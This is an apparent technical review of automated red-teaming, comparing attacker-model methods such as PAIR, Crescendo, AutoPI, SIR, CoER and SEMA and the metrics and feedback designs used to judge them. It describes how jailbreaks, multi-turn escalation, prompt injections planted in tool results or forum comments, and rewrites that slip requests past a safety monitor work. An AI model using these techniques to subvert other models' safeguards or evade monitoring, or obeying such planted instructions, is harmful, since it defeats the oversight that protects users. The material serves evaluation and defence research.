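# What an attacker language model should be allowed to see in automated red-teaming

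## How an automated red-teaming loop works

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make it misbehave so that its developer can find failures before anyone else exploits them. In automated red-teaming, a second language model, called the attacker, writes the test prompts. The target is the model or system being tested, which can be anything from a plain chatbot to an agent that reads email and makes payments. A judge then decides whether the target's response counts as a failure. The judge may be another language model, a small classifier, or a program that checks whether a payment went through. The most common failures are jailbreaks, in which the target complies with a request it should refuse, and prompt injections, in which it obeys an instruction that an outsider has planted in text it should only have read, such as a web page or email.

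People can do this by hand, often well, but slowly. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which presents an attacker model that the company trained and keeps in-house, gives two reasons for automating the work. Human exercises take too long to keep up with new models, and they produce too few examples, with too little variety, to train a more robust model.

A fixed list of known attacks is cheaper still, but it only measures resistance to that list. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, tried the stock injection that ships with AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, on the open model Qwen3.6-35B. It worked in 10.4% of roughly 950 scenarios. When an attacker model reworked the same text after each failure, up to 600 times, the figure rose to 68.2%. (That comparison doesn't separate the value of the feedback from the value of 600 extra tries.)

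### PAIR, step by step

The simplest complete example of an automated red-teaming loop is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to find jailbreaks with only ordinary query access to the target. Later attackers are easiest to describe as changes to PAIR.

Before the loop starts, the designer gives the attacker a standing instruction. It states the objective O, which is the behaviour the target should refuse, names one persuasion strategy (role-play, logical appeal or appeal to authority) and gives a few examples. The attacker then writes a prompt P and a short note on what went wrong last time and what to change. The program sends P to the target, which returns a reply R. The judge reads P and R and returns a score S, which is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. If S is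 1, the search ends. Otherwise, the program adds P, R and S to the attacker's history C and repeats the loop.

```
input: objective O, maximum number of rounds K
C ← empty history
repeat up to K times:
    P ← attacker(O, C)      # the attacker writes a prompt
    R ← target(P)           # the target receives P alone
    S ← judge(P, R)         # 1 = jailbroken, 0 = not
    if S = 1: return P
    C ← C + (P, R, S)       # only the attacker's history grows
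return failure
```

The attacker keeps a record of every failed attempt, but the target receives each prompt as the first message of a new conversation. Earlier failures therefore can't make the target more likely to refuse, and the attacker can't build towards a request over several turns, as in a multi-turn attack.

PAIR also runs several copies of this loop, called streams, in parallel, each with its own history. With N streams of at most K rounds each, the attacker sends at most N × K prompts per behaviour. Chao and colleagues chose 30 streams of at most three rounds, for a maximum of 90 prompts, after comparing more streams with more rounds per stream.

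Because the loop in the pseudocode stops at the first 1, every score in the history is a 0. A yes-or-no score therefore gives the attacker no information beyond the fact that there is another round, and the attacker learns about the target's behaviour only from R. The attacker's standing instruction describes a score from 1 to 10, which would be much more informative, since a rise from 2 to 5 signals partial progress. But the judge in the main experiments was Llama Guard, a safety classifier that outputs only safe or unsafe. So PAIR's headline results are poor evidence for the value of a graded score, even though PAIR in principle uses one.

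Those results are now history. On the 100 harmful behaviours of the JailbreakBench benchmark, Chao and colleagues reported success on 88% for Vicuna-13B, 73% for Gemini-Pro, 51% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for GPT-4, but only 4% for Llama-2 and 3% and 0% for two early Claude models. (PAIR's scores on targets from 2026 come up with the evidence on judge feedback.)

### What can flow back to the attacker

The designer can choose what to add to C in the line that extends it, and need not add exactly P, R and S. Most of the variation between methods comes from this choice. The possible additions fall into six channels.

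| Channel | What reaches the attacker | Setting in PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | The target's answer, whole or in part | Open |
| Refusal notice | A signal that the target declined, or that a filter blocked the prompt | No separate signal; the attacker must infer it from the reply |
| Score | The judge's number, or its yes or no | Open |
| Explanation | The judge's reasons | Closed; the attacker writes its own diagnosis |
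| Past attempts | A record of earlier prompts and their results | Open within a stream, closed between streams |
| Medium | How the attack is delivered and answered: text, image, speech, tool output | The attacker knows that it faces a language model which receives only P |

In working tools, these are settings. For PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.core.attack_config* contains a switch, on by default, for using scores as feedback, and a separate slot for a scorer that detects refusals. *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack*, the reference page for the toolkit's basic multi-turn attack, includes a stock message used to tell the attacker that a filter has blocked its request and to ask for a rewrite.

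Microsoft's *Attack Configuration* also covers targets that don't answer in text, such as image generators. The judge's rationale is then the only textual feedback available, so the attacker has to use it in place of the target's reply. In the image generator example, a judge with vision inspects the picture, and the attacker receives the judge's score or notice of a filter block.

In AutoPI, by contrast, the judge reads a condensed transcript of the agent's run and sends the attacker a failure mode from a fixed list (for example, that the agent treated the text as data) and one factual sentence explaining it. Damianakis and Psounis instruct the judge to diagnose the failure but never to prescribe a fix. The attacker also gets a list of its recent failed rewrites and the document that will contain its text, so that it can match the style. It never gets the target's system prompt, the target's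 hidden reasoning or any information about which defences are in place.

The channels carry overlapping information. Without the refusal notice, a competent attacker can usually still recognise a refusal by reading the reply. Without the score, it can still tell from the reply roughly how close the attempt came. An ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the difference, therefore measures what a channel adds to those still open. A small effect may only mean that the attacker got the same information from another channel.

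### Three uses of a verdict

A judge's verdict can also influence the search without entering the attacker's context, so "the attacker uses a judge" can describe quite different setups.

The most visible is to show the attacker the verdict, as PAIR does, and let it respond.

A program can instead use the verdict to select or stop. PAIR also does this, ending its search when the judge returns a 1. In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, a "True" from the judge ends the attack at once (Microsoft, 2026). The judge can therefore still decide when an attack stops, even with score feedback to the attacker switched off. *Value Probes* (2026) examines beam search, which extends several conversations in parallel and keeps the most promising; in one arm of its comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 rates the branches from 0 to 100. TAP, a tree-search descendant of PAIR, also prunes by score. In these searches, the scores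 affect more than when the attack stops. Even if the attacker never sees them, they guide its next attempt, because it continues from a conversation selected for its score.

The remaining use is as a training reward. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes the typical cycle: generate attacks, score the target's responses, select among them and drop duplicates, train the attacker on the result, load the new weights and repeat. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red with a two-sided version of this cycle, rewarding the attacker for causing a valid failure and the defending models for resisting while still finishing their tasks.

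Training an attacker with a reward stores the information in its weights, where it remains even when the context is empty. A trained attacker can therefore draw on a good deal of feedback in its first attempt. In the AutoPI comparison, an attacker called Climbing the Hill, trained by reinforcement learning against other targets, broke 42.6% of the AgentDojo scenarios on its first try, compared with 10.4% for the stock injection. Calling such an attacker "blind" on its first try is misleading because, although it has had no feedback from the current run, it has already learned from feedback in training.

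A scorer used in any of these ways is an in-loop judge. A held-out judge is a separate scorer that only measures the outcome and plays no part in the search. The red-teaming tools in Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, use a lightweight check inside the loop to decide when to stop and a separate judge to give the final verdict on the whole conversation. PAIR, by contrast, used Llama Guard both to end the search and to produce the published percentages, so a reply that Llama Guard wrongly marked unsafe would stop the search and count as a success.

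### Measuring the result

The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of test behaviours for which at least one attempt within the budget succeeds, according to the judge. For n behaviours and a budget of B prompts each,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1\le j\le B} J(P_{ij},R_{ij}),$$

where J is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The query budget B is the number of prompts that the attacker may send to the target for one behaviour. ASR@k allows k independent runs and counts a behaviour as broken if any run breaks it. PAIR's published figures are in effect ASR@30, for runs of three prompts each.

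The name is misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out: the rate counts goals reached, not attacks that worked. Raising the number of tries raises it with no improvement in the attacks at all. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then k tries succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

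A prompt that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, taking the best of 392 sampled replies per behaviour, and 31% for an older method, using a single reply per behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an apples-to-oranges comparison, and their criticism seems fair.

Definitions of attack success rate (ASR) vary, so the definition needs checking every time. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) divides successful attacks by all attempted attacks, and OpenAI likewise averages over attempts when it tracks how well newer models resist GPT‑Red. An attacker that needs 90 attempts for each behaviour and always succeeds on the last would score 100% by the definition above and about 1% by theirs. Damianakis and Psounis use ASR@k for success within the first k attempts of one continuing search, where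 later attempts may draw on earlier ones. This is equivalent to k independent single-prompt runs for a blind attacker but not for an adaptive one.

Attack methods with the same query budget can also use very different amounts of compute. In AutoPI's measurements, one attempt by a rival method, PIMiner, took about 14 GPU-seconds, compared with 0.6 for AutoPI, because PIMiner's attacker writes about ten thousand tokens each time. With the same amount of compute, PIMiner made 32 attempts per scenario and AutoPI made 529.

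ASR says nothing about whether the successes resemble one another. Diversity is how much the attacks differ, in wording or in strategy, and Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, describe the two usual ways of measuring it. One counts shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A score called Self-BLEU measures how far each prompt overlaps with the others in the set, so a lower value means more diversity. The other method converts each prompt into a vector, its embedding φ(x), which a model has learned to place near the vectors of similar texts, and averages the cosine distance over pairs:

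$$d(x,x') = 1-\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x')\rVert}.$$

Coverage is how many of the harm categories, behaviours or weaknesses of interest the attacks reach. Measuring it requires a list fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues combine 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles and report the share of the 154 combinations that have at least one prompt. They score the harmfulness of the replies separately. Damianakis and Psounis use a stricter measure, counting a technique as covered only once an attack using it has succeeded.

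A toy example shows how much these measures can differ. It has ten behaviours, two in each of five harm categories, and five attack strategies. Attackers A and B each elicit five behaviours. A uses role-play every time and elicits both behaviours in two categories and one in a third. B elicits one behaviour in each category, using a different strategy for each.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
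| ASR | 50% | 50% |
| Harm categories reached | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Strategies with a success | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pairs of successful attacks that differ in strategy | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Fixing the target's weakness to role-play deals with everything that A found and a fifth of what B found. If A invents new characters and vocabulary for each role-play, its n-gram overlap falls and its embedding distances grow. A becomes more diverse by both wording measures, but no entry in the table changes.

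Coverage has a blind spot of its own, since one lucky hit counts as much as fifty. An attacker with 96 successes by one strategy and one by each of four others covers all five. *ASPIRE* (2026) therefore also reports evenness, computed from the share p of successes in each of K categories:

$$H_{\mathrm{norm}} = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i.$$

This is 1 when the successes spread equally and 0 when they all fall in one category. The lopsided attacker scores about 0.14.

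Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods usually achieved diversity or effectiveness but rarely both. AutoPI shows the same trade-off within a single system, where two strategies were run against the same target with 529 attempts per scenario. Repeatedly refining AgentDojo's stock injection broke 67.0% of the scenarios with 20 of the 34 techniques on AutoPI's list. Trying the whole list first and then refining the failures broke 42.9% with 31 techniques.

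## Adaptive attackers against repeated blind attempts

An adaptive attacker can do better than a single fixed prompt both because it sees the results of its earlier attempts and because it gets more attempts. To measure the value of the feedback alone, an evaluator has to compare the adaptive attacker with a blind attacker that has the same query budget and writes every prompt as if it were the first.

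Some comparisons leave this blind attacker out. The attacker in *AutoAdv* (2025) talks with the target over several turns and revises its strategy after each reply. It succeeded 86% of the time within five turns, compared with 35% for single-turn attacks, and *AutoAdv* attributes the gap to the adaptive, iterative exchange. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. That is an upper limit, for reasons explained below, and the true success rate of five blind attempts could be anywhere between 35% and 88%. The gap may therefore come mostly from adaptation or mostly from extra attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) raises the same problem for multi-turn attacks in general. One method may beat another because it has better prompts, makes better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or has a larger search budget.

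### Computing the blind baseline

If one blind attempt at behaviour i succeeds with probability p_i, the blind attacker's ASR after T attempts is the earlier formula for repeated tries, averaged over all n behaviours:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{blind}}(T)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^T\right].$$

An evaluator has to calculate each behaviour's chance of success over all the attempts before averaging across behaviours. For example, if a blind attempt elicits one behaviour half the time and another never, ten attempts will almost certainly elicit only the first, so the true ASR is about 50%. Averaging the two probabilities first gives p = 0.25, and 1 − (1 − p)^10 is then 94%. Because the curve flattens as p grows, averaging first can overstate the blind attacker's success but never understate it, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that feedback is useless.

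The error can be just as large with real data. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) attacked several versions of a tool-using agent with prompt injections. Against one version, the first attempt succeeded in 15.0% of 1,187 cases. After eight separate attempts, two by each of four attackers, at least one had succeeded in 23.0% of cases. This would have been 73% if every case had the same 15% chance on every attempt. In most cases where the first attempt failed, the later ones failed too.

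For an adaptive attacker, the chance of success can change from one attempt to the next. If h_{i,t} is the chance that attempt t at behaviour i succeeds, given that the earlier ones failed, then its ASR is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{adaptive}}(T)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_{i,t})\right].$$

For a blind attacker, h_{i,t} = p_i on every attempt. Feedback helps on a behaviour if it raises the chance of success on later attempts above p_i. It can also lower that chance below p_i, for example if the attacker keeps refining an idea that was never going to work.

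### PAIR's depth test and a null result on Gemini

PAIR runs 30 streams of three rounds each, a configuration Chao and colleagues based on a test in which Mixtral attacked Vicuna in streams of up to 12 rounds. The first or second query was the most likely to produce a jailbreak, and returns diminished after that. In streams longer than 50 rounds, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck in a loop. With three rounds per stream, up to 30 of the 90 prompts are blind, and the other 60 come after only one or two failures.

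A blind attacker's successes also come early, because it succeeds on the easy behaviours first. In the two-behaviour example, half of its successes come on the first attempt and another quarter on the second, although its chance of success on each behaviour never changes. Chao and colleagues had no blind arm for comparison, so the clustering is compatible with either useful or useless feedback. The loops are more informative, since an attacker with no memory of its earlier attempts can't get stuck in a loop because of them.

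Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did run the comparison in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The Google DeepMind paper is mainly about using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In testing, an attacker model rewrote harmful requests to get them past a monitor and obtain a harmful answer. After a failure, it received its history, including whether each attempt had bypassed the monitor and whether it had jailbroken the model. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer was also at least as harmful as the one that a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request. This prevented the attacker from succeeding by making the request harmless.

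Kramár and colleagues ran the attacker 20 times on each of 100 requests, with up to ten turns per run. For each request, they used the share of runs that succeeded on the first turn as p_i and computed the success rate that T independent repeats of that turn would achieve. This rate was higher than the adaptive procedure's for every T above 1.

The blind attacker won even though the baseline estimate of its success rate was, if anything, slightly too low. If each blind attempt at a request has a true 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 40% of the time, but estimating the per-attempt chance from 20 runs and putting it into the formula gives 34% on average.

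In a follow-up, Kramár and colleagues optimised the attacker's prompt with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to evolve programs. First-turn success rose from 20% to 26%, and repeating the first turn still beat adapting. When they also showed the attacker three random successful and failed attacks from other runs, adapting beat repeating, though by a margin they call negligible. Even that small gain may matter little in practice, because if the borrowed successes were against the same request, the red team had already succeeded on it.

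The experiments don't test why adaptation lost, but anchoring is a plausible explanation. A model that reads its own failed attempts may write variations on them, while a model with an empty context starts fresh each time.

### The CoER ablation

The strongest-looking evidence for feedback comes from Zhang and colleagues. Their attacker can plant instructions in an agent's tool results several times during one task. Before each injection, the attacker sees the agent's public actions so far, its own earlier injections and a notice that they failed. Zhang and colleagues trained this attacker against a defending agent, froze it, and tested it against a Qwen3.5-9B agent that had received none of their defensive training. They then removed parts of the attacker's input, allowing at most three injections per task in every condition.

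| What the attacker saw | Successes in 1,187 cases | ASR | Loss in points, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 460 | 38.75% | – |
| Everything except its earlier attempts | 425 | 35.80% | 2.95 ± 3.9 |
| Everything except the agent's updated behaviour | 437 | 36.82% | 1.94 ± 3.9 |
| History from other tasks | 427 | 35.97% | 2.78 ± 3.9 |
| No execution traces or history | 351 | 29.57% | 9.18 ± 3.8 |

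The margins are not in the paper. They follow from the usual formula for the difference between two independent proportions,

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}},$$

with n = 1,187. Only the loss from removing everything clearly exceeds its margin. The three smaller losses could be noise, and so could their order.

The arms used the same cases, so a paired test might be more sensitive. That depends on how many cases changed outcome between two arms, in either direction, but Zhang and colleagues report only the totals. The loss of 2.95 points would reach the conventional 5% level only if fewer than about 320 of the 1,187 cases changed outcome. For the loss of 1.94 points, the limit is about 138. Neither calculation covers variation between training runs, because the study used only one trained attacker, evaluated with one seed. A separate run of the full-feedback arm with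 identical settings gave 39.26%, so results can differ by about half a point even when the settings stay the same.

The surviving 9.18 points probably measure the value of feedback only in part. The attacker in the arm without feedback also loses the trace of the agent's work, which is useful even before the first injection, when there is no failed attempt to learn from. The attacker is instructed to tie its text to whatever the agent is currently doing, which is hard without the trace. In another experiment with the same attacker and agent, a single injection with full context succeeded in 28.56% of cases, about as often as three injections without traces or history. The missing trace may have weakened every injection, or the later injections may have mostly repeated the first, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

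The arm with history from other tasks beat the arm with no traces or history by 6.4 points, well outside the margin. The attacker can't learn much from failures on other tasks about why this agent ignored this injection, so the part of the effect that depends on having the right history is closer to 2.8 points, and may be zero.

The ablation may also handicap the attacker. Zhang and colleagues first trained it on 3,995 successful conversations, with earlier attempts and their consequences in the input, and then continued with reinforcement learning in the same format. An attacker that has always had a history may do badly without one simply because the input is unfamiliar. Removing the history then measures how much this attacker relies on it, which may overstate how useful a history is. A fairer test would train a second attacker without history, using the same training budget, and compare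 the two.

Zhang and colleagues argue that feedback can't lower an attacker's best possible success rate, because an attacker with feedback can ignore it and use any strategy available without it. This is correct, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that any particular trained attacker will do better with feedback. A real language model can't reliably ignore what is in its context, and the Gemini result is an example of one doing worse with more information.

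### SIR: learning from failures on other tasks

In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare attackers with and without feedback, allowing each at most ten attempts per case. The targets are computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In each of the 50 cases, a comment is planted in a forum thread that the agent reads while doing a job for its user. An attack counts as a success only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal and finishes the user's job. A program checks both from the state of the machine.

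Without feedback, the attacker (Grok 4.3) writes each comment afresh, choosing from 11 general principles that Xiong and colleagues supplied. With feedback, a second copy of Grok 4.3 reads the record of each failed run, works out what blocked the attack and writes a new principle for getting around it. These principles go into a library of at most five, which is available for all later attempts on every case. In a separate experiment, Xiong and colleagues froze the library and gave the attacker one attempt at each of 50 new cases, built around a user job that was not used in the learning.

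| Target | Up to ten attempts, no feedback | Up to ten attempts, with feedback | One attempt on new cases, no library | One attempt on new cases, frozen library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 13 of 50 |

Xiong and colleagues ran the repeated blind attempts, so this comparison needs no formula for the blind arm, unlike the Gemini comparison. The gains are large, but so are the margins. By the same calculation as before, the gain is 20 points on Opus 4.6 with a margin of about 19, 14 points on Opus 4.8 with a margin of 14.5, and 20 points on Gemini with a margin of 14.5. The cases are also less independent than 50 separate tests, because they combine only two user jobs with different attacker goals, and the shared library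 connects them further. Xiong and colleagues note that the results may also depend on the order of the cases. Still, all three targets moved in the same direction, both here and in the experiment with new cases, which makes a real effect likely, even if its size is uncertain.

The attacker learned mostly about the target in general. On Opus 4.6, successful cases took 1.2 runs on average, so at least 21 of the 27 successes came on the first attempt at the case. In those cases the attacker had no previous failure on the same case to learn from, though it could draw on failures from earlier cases. The frozen library's results also support this, since it helped on new cases where the attacker had only one attempt.

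Xiong and colleagues also adapted MUZZLE, which refines its comment separately for each case using feedback from real runs, and tested it with the same attacker model and the same cap of ten runs. It broke 7, 4 and 3 of the 50 cases on the three targets, fewer than the blind version of SIR on each. The two attackers have different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, but it does show that a blind attacker with good starting ideas can beat an adaptive one.

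The cap covers runs of the target but not the analysis of failures. That analysis costs up to $10 per round, which is little compared with the $150 to $250 that a round of 50 runs costs on the Claude models. On Gemini a round costs $25, so the total spent on analysis could have paid for up to four more blind rounds. The equal-compute comparison by Damianakis and Psounis avoids this problem and also counts any one-time training.

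### How both sets of results can be right

Part of the conflict disappears if we separate learning within a behaviour from learning across behaviours. In the Gemini experiments, showing the attacker its own failures on the current request did not help. Optimising its prompt over many requests raised first-turn success by six points, and SIR's library serves much the same purpose. Neither result shows that an attacker gains more from reading its last failure than from trying again without seeing it.

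The difficulty of the behaviours matters as well. Suppose that feedback makes an attacker slightly worse on easy behaviours, by anchoring it to its first idea, but better on hard ones, where its first idea almost never works. With invented numbers:

| | Chance on a first attempt | Chance on each later attempt, with feedback | ASR after ten blind attempts | ASR after ten adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
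| Easy behaviour | 20% | 15% | 89% | 81% |
| Hard behaviour | 1% | 5% | 10% | 38% |

The same adaptive attacker does worse than repeated blind attempts on a benchmark of easy behaviours and better on a benchmark of hard ones. In this example, the adaptive attacker does better overall once hard behaviours make up more than about 22% of the test. Difficulty can't fully explain this, though, because SIR gained as many cases on Opus 4.6, its easiest target, as on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

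Attackers also differ in how well they use feedback. The Gemini experiments used a prompted attacker, while OpenAI trained GPT‑Red with a tool for querying the defending model during an attack. With the same number of queries, GPT‑Red did better when it made them in sequence, with earlier results in its context, than when it made them independently, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. This is direct evidence that learning within a single attack can help, at least for an attacker that has practised it. But the handicap problem from CoER may apply here too, since GPT‑Red wasn't trained to make independent queries.

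*Red-TTT* (2026) largely avoids that problem. Its blind arm is a frozen attacker that samples many prompts, and its adaptive arm starts from the same attacker but updates a small set of added weights as results come in from the target. These weights reset for each behaviour. With the same number of generated prompts, the adaptive arm had the higher ASR in every configuration tested and succeeded on some hard behaviours where the blind arm never did. The same classifier supplied both the reward and the reported ASR, but an independent judge ranked the two arms in the same order. The prompt budget doesn't count the computation for weight updates, so the result applies best when queries to the target are the main constraint.

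## Showing the attacker the target's replies

A score of 0 shows that an attempt failed, but the target's reply can show how. Suppose an attacker hides a forbidden request inside a request for a short story. The target might take the request at face value and write a harmless story, write the story but leave out the dangerous passage, or decline to write anything. A yes-or-no judge returns 0 in all three cases. An attacker that reads the reply can tell a misreading from a refusal and see which parts of the request the target fulfilled or declined. A graded score would separate these cases by degree, but it still wouldn't identify the missing passage.

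When the target is an agent, its final reply may not show why an attack failed. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, point out that different failures can end in the same harmless action. An agent that finishes its user's job and ignores a planted instruction may have recognised the instruction and rejected it, never retrieved the page that contained it, or run into a tool error. Each failure needs a different revision, so the attacker needs to see the agent's tool calls and their results as well as its final reply.

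### Crescendo

The target's replies matter most in Crescendo, a multi-turn attack introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024). Unlike PAIR, it keeps the target in one continuing conversation. The attacker starts with a harmless question about the general subject, and each later message asks the target to go a little further with something in its last answer.

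The target's replies fill its context with text that it wrote itself, which makes the next step look like a continuation even if the attacker never reads them. An attacker that can read the replies can also use them to choose that step.

Russinovich and colleagues tested the effect on the target with a three-message conversation that led Llama-2 70B to use a swear word. With all three messages, the model's estimated chance of complying was 99.9%. Without the opening message, it was 17.3%. When the last message named the subject outright instead of referring back to the target's answer, the chance fell below 1%. These figures come from one example and compare the probabilities of two opening words, one typical of compliance and one of refusal, so they illustrate the mechanism more than they measure it. None of the messages depended on what the target wrote, so all three could have been fixed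 in advance. The test is good evidence for keeping the replies in the target's context, but no evidence that the attacker has to see them.

The automated version does show the attacker the target's replies. Before the conversation starts, the attacker model receives the task, a description of the method and examples of successful conversations. In each round, it gets the target's latest reply and a log of its earlier questions, each with a summary of the reply and the judge's verdict (a success flag and a percentage). The attacker returns its next question and a summary of the latest reply, and the program adds the summary to the log. If the target refuses, the program backtracks by deleting the exchange from the target's conversation, but it leaves the question in the attacker's log.

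The attacker therefore sees the exact wording of the reply it is about to build on, but only the gist of older ones. It also sees a graded score throughout, so Crescendo's results measure the combined effect of showing the attacker replies and scores.

Those results were a large advance in 2024. Russinovich and colleagues ran each method ten times on 50 harmful tasks, using GPT-4 as the attacker for methods that needed one.

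| | Average success per run, GPT-4 | At least one success in ten runs, GPT-4 | Average success per run, Gemini Pro | At least one success in ten runs, Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-Shot Jailbreak | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |

A fifth method, Chain of Attack, reached 22% and 24% with its default parallel runs. Crescendo's advantage over the other methods was 16 to 34 percentage points on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro. The paper's abstract gives 29–61% and 49–71% because it expresses the gaps as shares of Crescendo's own success rate. The gaps shrink considerably when every method gets ten runs, at least against the stronger rivals.

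Crescendo works better on recent models than PAIR's original results might suggest. *MT-JailBench* reports that Crescendo, with Qwen-2.5-32B as the attacker and at most 20 messages to the target, had success rates of 25% on GPT-5, 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 63% on Gemini 3 Pro.

### Conversations written in advance

Crescendo reads the target's replies as it goes, while the Contextual Interaction Attack uses a single model call to write all its messages before the conversation begins. The Contextual Interaction Attack's success rate per run was about 21 percentage points lower than Crescendo's on GPT-4 and 40 points lower on Gemini Pro. But Crescendo also had the judge's scores and could rephrase a question after a refusal, so we can't attribute the whole gap to reading the replies.

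*MT-JailBench* compares five multi-turn attacks more fairly. It allows each attack at most five turns and ten messages to the target, and it counts a success only if three judges agree.

| Attack | When it writes its messages | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Turn by turn | 67.3% | 18.3% | 63.5% | 45.9% |
| X-Teaming | Turn by turn, from a plan | 59.8% | 25.2% | 59.1% | 39.0% |
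| Chain of Attack | In advance | 44.7% | 11.3% | 40.3% | 34.6% |
| ActorBreaker | In advance | 19.5% | 10.7% | 17.6% | 18.9% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | In advance | 17.6% | 7.6% | 28.9% | 22.6% |

On every target, both attacks that write turn by turn beat all three that write in advance. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the replies, because the three that plan ahead can revise a message when it fails, and the five attacks follow quite different strategies. A narrower experiment changed only the component of Crescendo that writes its messages. Success against GPT-4o dropped substantially, and *MT-JailBench* suggests this may be because the original component makes better use of the replies. The replacement components also differ in their instructions, which could have contributed to the drop.

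An attacker that follows a fixed script cannot recover if its plan fails. In *SoK*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 multi-turn methods and describe fixed scripts as reproducible and needing few resources to run, but ill-suited to a target that resists the planned route. Their experiments suggest that success depends more on how deliberately an attack spreads its intent over the turns than on longer context or more queries. A script can spread its intent deliberately without any feedback.

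The best example is SEMA, by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*. Its attacker writes the whole conversation in one go and never sees a reply, and only the target's answer to the last message counts. On 159 behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark, it succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini in 79.8% of single attempts, compared with 47.8% for Crescendo. (SEMA's margins on other targets are less informative, because Feng and colleagues had Crescendo converse with GPT-4.1-mini and then tried the resulting messages elsewhere.)

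Feng and colleagues argue that reading the target's replies can mislead an attacker. If the target deflects a question about a crime by discussing the ethics of the crime, an attacker that builds on that answer may end up in a harmless discussion. They call this intent drift. It is a plausible weakness of Crescendo, which works by building on the target's last answer.

But SEMA's attacker got its feedback earlier, through reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues ran its scripts against a Llama model and rewarded it when the model's final answers were harmful, detailed and on the original subject. Crescendo's attacker had no such training. Measuring the value of live replies would require training SEMA's attacker a second time with the replies visible and comparing the two versions.

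A replay experiment helps to reconcile these results. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took successful conversations by two adaptive attackers, X-Teaming and TROJail, and removed the earliest attacker messages. They then sent the rest, word for word, in a new conversation in which the target wrote new replies. If the original conversation reached a score of v, and a replay of its last k messages reached ṽ_k, the effective horizon is the shortest ending that recovers the score to within a tolerance ε:

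$$H_{\mathrm{eff}}=\min\{k:\ \tilde v_k\ge v-\epsilon\}.$$

The effective horizon averaged 50–60% of the original length for conversations of three or more turns. In 111 successful five-turn conversations by X-Teaming, it averaged 51%, or between two and three messages. Taking the shortest success among several replays may make this figure too low, since the target's replies vary by chance.

So messages that an attacker wrote in answer to one set of replies often work just as well with another set. Wei and colleagues note that the attacker may still have needed the dropped turns to discover the later messages. If so, reading replies would matter mainly for finding a good sequence and much less for carrying it out. This fits SEMA, whose attacker did its searching during training.

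### How much of each reply to pass on

Once the designer decides to show replies, there is still the question of how much to show.

| Method | Latest reply | Earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Up to 150 tokens, word for word | The same, for every attempt in the stream |
| Crescendo | Word for word | The attacker's own summaries |
| AutoPI | A failure mode and one sentence from the judge | A list of recent failed rewrites |
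| SEMA | Nothing | Nothing |

In PAIR, Chao and colleagues let the target generate at most 150 tokens, roughly 110 words, so the judge sees no more of the reply than the attacker does. That is enough to recognise most refusals, but the attacker would misjudge how close it came when a long answer opens with warnings and then complies, or starts helpfully and stops short of the harmful part. Feng and colleagues allowed 300 tokens for their smaller targets and 500 for GPT-4.1-mini. PAIR's ablations vary the attacker model, the number and depth of streams and the attacker's instructions, but not the length of the replies.

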